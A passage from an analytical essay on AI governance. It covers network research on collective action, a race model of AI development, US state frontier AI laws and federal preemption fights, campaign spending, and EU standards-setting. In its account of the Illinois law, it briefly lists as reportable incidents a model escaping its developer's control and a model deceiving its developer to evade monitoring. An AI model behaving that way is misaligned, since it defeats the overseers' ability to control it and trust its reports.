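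Dense ties were associated with a belief that everyone in the estuary agreed about its problems, but this belief was not significantly related to joint activity. Scholz and colleagues interpret the result as favouring the issue network over the policy community, since partners with different interests worked together without first sharing values. That is encouraging for a field as divided as AI policy. However, the activities they counted mostly benefit both partners, and none resembles giving up a product that a competitor will keep selling.

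### Tests where the risk is higher

*The evolution of self-organizing communication networks in high-risk social-ecological systems* (2014) provides the missing high-risk case. Berardo surveyed people and organisations concerned with Argentina's San Antonio river basin, where towns compete for scarce water, treat sewage poorly and barely enforce their rules. In 2010, respondents rated the basin's environment 2.8 out of 10 on average. The network had 59 members that year and 70 the next. Berardo used almost the same model as in the American study, so the results are easy to compare.

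| | Ten American estuaries, lower risk | San Antonio basin, higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Popular partners | Preferred | Preferred, contrary to the hypothesis |
| Reciprocal ties | Preferred | No clear preference, contrary to the hypothesis |
| Closed triangles | No clear preference | Preferred, as predicted |

Berardo concluded that organisations in the basin faced coordination and cooperation problems at once, and that the sharp contrast in the original hypothesis may be too simple. A network can also have the right structure for detecting cheats but leave out everyone able to punish them. In the basin, the best-connected members were environmental groups and research bodies, which could spread information but could not make anybody obey a rule. None of the six local governments reported getting environmental information from any of the other five.

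*How Do Institutions Address Collective-Action Problems?* describes earlier studies, including research on service contracts, as agreeing with the hypothesis. By contrast, Bodin, Baird and colleagues (2020), in *The impacts of trust, cost and risk on collaboration in environmental governance*, start from recent findings that cast doubt on it. They propose that bridging ties can also support cooperation if participants trust the process enough. In four UNESCO biosphere reserves, bridging structures appeared where trust was high or where participants thought failure would have minor consequences. They call the evidence tentative, but it suggests that trust can sometimes replace mutual surveillance.

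Organisations may also choose partners for reasons that have little to do with the problem they are working on. Nohrstedt and Bodin (2020), in *Collective Action Problem Characteristics and Partner Uncertainty as Drivers of Social Tie*, studied managers who responded to a large wildfire in Sweden. The managers formed ties partly according to their tasks, but less so when they were unsure about the other organisation. Nohrstedt and Bodin take this to mean that people avoid risky partners before they think about collective performance. Hedlund, Bodin and Nohrstedt (2021), in *Policy issue interdependency and the formation of collaborative networks*, compared two policy venues and found that the choice of partner did not follow the links between policy issues in either venue.

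These last results suggest that the right ties may not form by themselves. Developers that distrust each other have the greatest need for ties that let them check each other's conduct, but they may be the least likely to form them.

### Several forums at once

All of these games have a single set of players and a single choice, but organisations usually meet in several settings. The political scientist Norton Long described local politics in 1958 as an ecology of games, and Lubell and colleagues have developed the idea into a theory of governance. In their version, a game consists of a set of actors who make collective decisions under the rules of one forum, such as a planning process or an interest group association. Many games run at the same time in a policy field, with the same actors playing in several, and a decision in one forum can improve or worsen outcomes in another.

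Lubell and colleagues studied water policy around San Francisco Bay, which had more than 100 forums. A 2008 survey asked participants to name up to three forums they had taken part in and the organisations they had worked with there. It received 167 responses, a rate of about 51 percent, and produced a network of 387 organisations. The researchers then compared this network with simulated ones to see which patterns occurred more often than chance, geography and general levels of activity would explain.

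State and federal agencies were the most central organisations, as expected given their money, expertise and legal powers. Government agencies, water districts and environmental groups also tended to meet the same partners in more than one forum. These repeated meetings are equivalent to a bonding tie, because an organisation that breaks its word in one forum will face the same people in the next. Lubell and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with the risk hypothesis, but note that water districts and environmental groups often form competing coalitions. Some of the overlap may therefore come from allies organising against opponents, which would not help the two sides cooperate.

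The second game among the six developers shows why overlapping forums could matter. A developer gains 1 by defecting in that game. If the same six also share a testing service worth 1.5 to each, and a defector loses access to it, defecting leaves a developer worse off. The loss of access is the penalty, so nobody has to create a new one. However, the members of the other forum must be willing to exclude a defector. The Data Center Coalition, for instance, has no obvious reason to expel OpenAI or Anthropic for breaking a safety promise.

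Links between forums can also do harm, since a quarrel over legislation in one could end successful cooperation on testing in another. A forum that everyone depends on is a weak point because it may lose its funding, make a mistake that spreads to everyone, or favour one side. But a network with no centre would probably fail to coordinate anything. Lubell and colleagues think the best arrangement lies between these extremes and admit that this is imprecise.

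### Which problems AI developers face

Agreeing on a shared format for test results is mostly a coordination problem. If every developer reports dangerous-capability tests in the same way, outsiders can compare models, and a developer gains little by using a format that nobody else reads. A well-connected evaluator or standards group could establish a shared format without the power to punish. Developers may still disagree about which format to use, because each would prefer the one it has already built. Scholz and colleagues note that a central organisation can steer the outcome towards its own preference. The others may accept a mediocre format because it is better than having none.

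Incident reporting involves both a coordination problem and a cooperation problem. Developers have to coordinate on what counts as an incident and where to send reports. Sending a report requires cooperation, because a company that discloses a serious failure bears the embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit, while its rivals learn how to avoid the same mistake. This resembles the game in which a player who shows restraint adds 1 to everyone's payoff but gives up 2. A broker who only collects and circulates reports will probably receive just the harmless ones. Getting the others requires a way to notice what a company has left out, or protection that makes disclosure less damaging.

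Slowing development is the clearest candidate for a cooperation problem. A developer that carries on while others wait may gain customers, staff and investment, and it still enjoys part of whatever safety their delay provides. Under the risk hypothesis, closed ties should help here, such as those among evaluators who inspect several developers and share findings, or safety staff who meet often enough to notice inconsistencies in a rival's account. Antitrust law limits such ties between competing firms. Some company policies promise restraint on condition that rivals do the same, which can settle doubts about whether others will join but does not remove the temptation to cheat in secret.

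Shrestha, Berardo and Feiock, in *Solving Institutional Collective Action Problems in Multiplex Networks*, extend the hypothesis to organisations that have formal and informal ties at the same time. An AI developer, for example, might have a contract with an evaluator while engineers at the two organisations talk regularly. The contract can give the evaluator a right of access, and the engineers are more likely to know what to ask for.

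None of the network studies here covers AI companies, and water policy is only a loose analogy. Estuary agencies can expect to deal with one another for decades, and they are less likely than AI companies to go out of business because another organisation moved faster.

### Races, and the dispute over payoffs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which removes the risk. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus its safety level. A team's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins safely, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

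Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by *d*, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls by half, safety doubles to 0.6.

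Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams, greater enmity and more information can all increase the danger. Information can do so because teams that know more about their own and one another's capabilities may take greater risks. This complicates the case for dense ties. Ties support restraint when they reveal whether a rival has kept its promise, but they may undermine it when they reveal how close the rival is to overtaking. An inspector could in principle report whether a company has kept its promise without revealing its progress, although a company's test results tend to show both.

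The model leaves out much of what might prevent this outcome. The race happens once, so teams can't punish each other later, and they can't make binding promises. The outcome also depends heavily on the assumption that one winner takes the prize. If several companies can earn good profits from similar models, the lead is worth less, and they have less reason to take risks to get it.

A more basic objection is that people disagree about the payoffs themselves. In the earlier game with six developers, each one that restrained added 1 to everyone's payoff at a cost of 2 to itself. If it adds *v* instead, each developer gets 6*v* − 2 when all six restrain, so joint restraint is worthwhile only if *v* is above one third. If *v* is above 2, a developer's own share of the benefit covers its cost, so it should restrain even if no others do. The developers have a cooperation problem only when *v*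 is between those two values.

A company that thinks catastrophe likely may put *v* at 3 and hold back whatever its rivals do. One that thinks the danger exaggerated may put it at 0.2 and regard the agreement as a mistake. A third may put *v* below zero because it believes it is more careful than its competitors and that its own restraint would let worse developers take the lead. Monitoring would not persuade the sceptical company to hold back, since it is not hiding anything. That would take either evidence that raised its estimate or a penalty above 1.8, the amount it expects to gain by carrying on. Companies' own reports of *v* would be unreliable, because a company that wants to avoid restraint has a reason to understate it.

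## Legislatures, executives and courts as points of access

A legislature can penalise a developer that sees no point in restraint, which an agreement among willing companies cannot do. The United States has many places to seek such a law. Each of the fifty states has its own legislature and governor. Congress, the president, federal agencies and the courts can also make, change or block a rule. Political scientists call these places access points.

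### Venue shopping and veto players

In 1991, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the case of American nuclear power to explain how a policy that looks settled can change quickly. Opponents of nuclear power made little headway with the officials and committees that promoted the industry, so they took their objections to other committees, state regulators and the courts, where people saw the subject differently. Taking an issue to the access point most likely to give the result one wants is called venue shopping. Companies also do this. According to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, OpenAI was promoting its economic proposals, such as tax reform, in the states because it saw a higher chance of success there.

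George Tsebelis calls a person or body a "veto player" if a policy cannot change without their agreement. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and it makes change harder if the new player's views are far from those of the others. A U.S. federal law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators acting together are in effect another veto player.

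A bill has to get past every veto player in one venue, but its supporters can try again in another. Suppose a state bill needs approval from two chambers and a governor, and each would approve it with an independent probability of 0.585. The chance that all three approve is 0.585³, or about 0.2. If campaigners try the same bill in five such states, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, or about 67 percent. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

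States do not decide independently, because legislators copy laws from other states, which political scientists call diffusion. Suppose the five states decide in turn, and each state's probability of adopting the rule rises from 0.2 to 0.6 once another state has adopted it. The chance that all five adopt is then 0.2 × 0.6⁴, about eighty times what it would be if they decided independently. The chance that at least one adopts stays the same, because the first state to adopt has no other state to copy.

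Opponents can also work in every state at once. Suppose a national campaign against the rule has a probability of 0.5, and each state's probability of adopting the rule is 0.05 with the campaign and 0.35 without it. The average is still 0.2, but each state is now more likely to adopt the rule if other states do.

| Assumption | At least one state adopts | All five adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 67% | 0.03% |
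| Diffusion after the first adoption | 67% | 2.6% |
| Shared opposition | 56% | 0.26% |

For frontier AI, the first column may matter more than the second. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. One large state can therefore regulate all of them. However, Congress can override all the state laws at once. If there is a 30 percent chance that it does, the chance of having at least one law in force falls from 67 percent to 47 percent.

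### From California to Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on severe harms from the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the vetoed bill had larger penalties and would have required developers to guard against others misusing their models. SB 53 instead relies mostly on disclosure. Developers must publish a safety framework and reports on their models, tell the state about serious incidents, and not punish employees who raise concerns.

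The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the new bill, according to the California Legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups were "opposed unless amended", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists what the bill's supporters gave up "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and accepted instead an annual report to the legislature recommending changes.

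The California Senate accepted the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Newsom is the clearest case of someone who moved from opposition to support. It is harder to say whether industry did, because the bill itself changed substantially in its critics' favour. A group that is "opposed unless amended" is offering to stop objecting, without promising to endorse the result. Anthropic was already more favourable to such laws than the trade groups. Axios reported that it has backed state transparency bills while also asking for a federal standard.

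New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted. The two states therefore probably influenced each other. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended RAISE Act with the California law as measures that require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

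Illinois copied most of this and restored the audits that California had dropped. Its SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to the software company Airia (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the terms. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

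Advocates lost the audit requirement in one state and won it in another within about nine months. They would have had no second venue if a single national legislature had decided the matter.

The auditor checks only whether the company has met the law's requirements for a safety framework. The company writes that framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and can revise it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law can therefore make a company's promise enforceable while it stands, but it doesn't require rivals to make the same promise or stop the company from promising less later.

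The penalties are small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the heaviest duties, and later violations cost at most $3 million each. Embarrassment, lost customers or a worried board may matter more to a company than the fine.

Illinois also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the final vote exempts these reports from freedom of information requests and has the state publish anonymised summaries each year from 2029. Confidentiality makes honest reporting less damaging to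 a company, but it also prevents rivals from using the reports to check on one another.

Diffusion has not worked everywhere. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, with the same computing threshold and $500 million cutoff for the heaviest duties. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate. This is the shared opposition in the third row of the table, since one administration can send the same letter to any state. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

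### How AI becomes a partisan issue

The lopsided vote in Illinois is unusual for American politics. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied what makes AI a partisan issue. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. They also followed four AI measures through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

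The legislators agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans also thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies.

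Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers of partisanship: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy field they attach the issue to. An Idaho bill on software that helps decide which defendants to release before trial illustrates the first two. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. After objections, the sponsors dropped that requirement but kept public access to how the software works, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which the software threatened, had helped draft the bill.

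In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 bill requiring employers to tell applicants that AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race. Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote in 2021, but a facial recognition bill attracted Republican support the next year. Jacobson and colleagues think it helped that the second bill covered schools as well as the police. They call this "subsystem shopping" because the sponsors stayed in the same legislature but moved the issue into a friendlier policy field.

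They also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which a disclosure rule passes with votes from both parties because one sees it as a first step and the other hopes it will prevent further regulation. SB 53 could be an example. The Illinois audit requirement fits the theory less well, since it is stricter than disclosure and still passed the House with no votes against, possibly because it burdens a few very large developers and not the employers, insurers and small firms found in every legislator's district.

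The survey is weak evidence about the present. It predates ChatGPT, nobody from California or Texas answered, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. The case studies include only measures that passed, so they cannot show how often partisanship defeats a bill.

### Attempts at preemption

Opponents of state AI laws can fight them one at a time or seek preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, they tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

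The White House then turned to means that did not need Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also bars states with "onerous" AI rules from receiving part of the money in a federal broadband programme. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

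An executive order can direct federal officials and attach some conditions to funding, but it cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the question by late November 2026.

A lawsuit can lead a state to change a law without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder version based on notifying people. The suits may not have been the main cause, but a state that expects years of litigation against the federal government has a reason to compromise even if it thinks it would win. Colorado's act was not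 a frontier safety law, so the case is weak evidence of how SB 53 or the Illinois audits would fare in court.

Congress remains the only body that could settle the question quickly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state laws.

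On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children.

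The November elections changed the bargaining. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaces the bar on state rules with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

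Neither camp can easily pass a law alone. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but a bill that overrides strong state laws would now have to pass a Democratic House. The veto players that make a federal safety law hard to pass therefore also make state laws hard to override.

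Even within the new majority, House leaders compete to control points of access. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

### Rival campaign money

The dispute over preemption also drew money into the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and favours light federal rules. Public First followed a few months later to counter it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported on the contest just after the November vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

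| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

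Brockman and Amodei gave as individuals. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections.

The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race.

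Bores lost in June, and other legislators may have taken his defeat as a warning. His defeat also hurt the winning side, as Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after heavy pushback from OpenAI's employees. Supporting candidates did not reliably secure their agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

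Public First had a more concrete success. It helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act, to the House, where they can vote on whether to override state AI laws like their own. The group cannot claim all the credit, since two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

Money is more effective at blocking a law than at passing one. A group that wants a federal law has to win over the House, the Senate and the president, while its opponent needs only one of them. This advantage is smaller in the states, because a group that blocks a bill in Utah could still face a similar one in Illinois.

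### A common floor or a patchwork

Lawyers disagree about whether the three frontier laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created one, because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to an emerging patchwork.

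A company can follow one practice in several states if their requirements differ only in strictness, but not if they conflict. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, and the Utah bill would have allowed 15 days. A company that reported every incident to both states within 72 hours would have met both deadlines, so the stricter rule would have become the common one. If one state required companies to publish what another required them to keep secret, no single practice would satisfy both.

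The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois currently differ mostly in strictness. Morrison Foerster advises developers to start preparing for the Illinois law by reviewing the documents they already have for the other two. The extra audit Illinois requires costs money but does not make it harder to comply elsewhere.

The best evidence of a patchwork comes from other AI laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said at a debate that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035,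 but most of that is extra tax revenue its own economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Schruers also worries about small businesses, but the frontier laws largely spare them.

The objection that state laws provoke a federal response is stronger. The executive order, the letter to Utah and the first version of the FRONTIER Act were all reactions to what states had done or were about to do. Yet by early December 2026, none of these had removed a frontier safety law. State action may also have raised the standard a federal law has to meet. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if those rules include equivalent independent audits, so a federal law without them would relieve developers of the state requirement only by preempting it.

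Floor preemption would probably suit safety advocates better than the present arrangement, since it would cover developers even if a state repealed its law. Companies would gain less, because they would still have to watch fifty legislatures for stricter rules. It would also be hard to judge whether a state law was more protective than the federal one if, for example, it required faster incident reports but no audits. Courts would have to decide unless Congress gave that job to an agency.

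## How public standards bodies turn promises into requirements

A law can require "adequate testing" without defining "adequate." The American frontier AI laws leave most of that definition to the developer, and California requires only that a company explain how its safety framework uses national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice. Standards bodies write many of these documents. A standard is a published technical specification that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Much of the work of writing one is replacing vague terms like "adequate" with criteria an auditor can measure.

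### From a phrase to a test

Suppose a developer promises to test adequately whether its model helps people attack computer networks. Before an auditor can check this, somebody has to specify which requests to try and how many, who runs the test, and which safeguards are switched on. They also have to specify what counts as a failure, how many failures are acceptable, and what the developer must do if there are more. The developer must also keep records, because the auditor usually arrives after the test is done.

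The number of requests in a test can matter more than the headline limit. Suppose a standard lets a model comply with at most 1 percent of dangerous requests, and a model passes if it refuses every request in the test. With 50 requests, a model that complies 3 percent of the time still has a 22 percent chance of passing (0.97⁵⁰). With 299 requests, its chance falls to about 0.01 percent. A committee that agrees on the 1 percent limit but settles for 50 requests would therefore enforce the limit only weakly. But companies could reasonably object to the longer test, since a model that complies at half the permitted rate would fail it 78 percent of the time.

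In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described the EU's checklist for judging whether a standard is precise enough to support a law. The standard's text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and let others verify compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of its maker. A standard could therefore require a product to reach a pass mark on a named test, but not require the company to "use suitably qualified testers."

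### Who writes standards, and in what order

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 has worked on international AI standards since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which have one vote each and send experts from companies, universities and government. The European committees CEN and CENELEC set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It writes standards both for general use and to support EU law.

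The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, has no power to regulate AI companies. It publishes voluntary guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and in 2025 it began writing preliminary drafts for standards bodies to take over. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI can therefore learn which tests work on frontier models, but it cannot make developers use them.

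A formal standard passes through roughly the same stages internationally and in Europe.

| Stage | What happens | How participants can delay or dilute the text |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start and offer experts | Narrow the scope so that a difficult subject stays out |
| Working draft | A small group of experts writes the text | Dispute definitions, or offer a rival draft |
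| Committee comment | National bodies send comments, and the group answers each one | Submit many comments, or ask for exceptions |
| Ballot or public enquiry | National bodies vote on a nearly final text; in Europe, anyone can comment through them | Vote against it unless the group makes specific changes |
| Final vote and publication | Members approve the text, usually with only editorial changes | Organise enough negative votes to send it back |

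ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue. This does not require unanimity, so a single company has no formal veto. But a company can keep raising an objection that the chair has to try to resolve, and the quickest way to resolve it is often to weaken the verb. In a standard, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so changing "shall" to "should" can remove a duty while leaving the rest of the sentence intact.

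The ballot nevertheless gives the argument an end point, which Heclo thought issue networks lacked. That end is temporary, since ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but until the next review a company that dislikes the result cannot reopen the text merely by producing another study.

### Europe's late standards

Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the most useful standards are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

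In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems and expected them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

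The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports two decisions by the CEN-CENELEC technical board to support JTC 21's work. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also sped up the process by giving up some of the openness that had slowed agreement. They allowed a small drafting group to finish the most delayed texts, and let a standard skip the separate final vote if the enquiry vote was favourable.

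The first harmonised standard arrived a year later. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. The other standards were still in development. The EU has therefore settled how a company should organise its work, which an auditor can check from documents, but not yet most of the tests that a system must pass.

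By then legislators had postponed the deadlines for companies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, will start on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies needed "standards, specifications and guidelines" before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

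The benefit of slowing a committee depends on whether a late standard also delays the legal duties. Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by fixed final dates at the latest. A participant who disliked the duties could have postponed them by prolonging the drafting. The final law sets dates that do not depend on the standards. This removes much of the reward for delay, though companies, having won one postponement, may hope for another. The drafting problems that officials found would be enough to explain the delay so far, without any sabotage.

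### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot find out whom its experts work for. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint in September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The letter points out that private organisations write harmonised standards, but that the EU's Court of Justice treats the standards as part of EU law. It adds that JTC 21 has to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

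The Commission replied that it had no official statistics. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. A task group sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee.

The headcount does not refute the complaint. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount does not record who drafts the text or attends every meeting. But the critics' claim is equally hard to verify, because the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

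Cost probably limits participation more than formal rules do. An expert may spend years in meetings, and somebody has to pay for that time. The EU gives annual grants to four organisations that represent wider interests in standard-setting of all kinds, of which AI is only a part:

| Organisation | Interests represented | Average annual EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
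| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Appears to follow the work without taking an active part |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year. Grant size alone doesn't determine how active a group is. The trade unions receive the smallest grant but lead a task group, while the environmental coalition receives more than twice as much and mostly observes. All four groups still report difficulty with long procedures, the cost of taking part and uneven access at national level.

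The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that technical specifications need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It also rejects the complainant's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but it does little to justify keeping their employees' affiliations secret, since a committee can publish a list of employers without excluding any of them.

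The Commission also argues against disclosure on the grounds that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. Until lists of participants are public, outsiders cannot check whether a requirement became weaker at the request of the companies it would bind.

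### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The standards described so far concern uses of AI such as screening job applicants. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which has become the EU's main attempt to make frontier safety promises specific. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised methods and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets out procedures and deadlines for meeting these duties.

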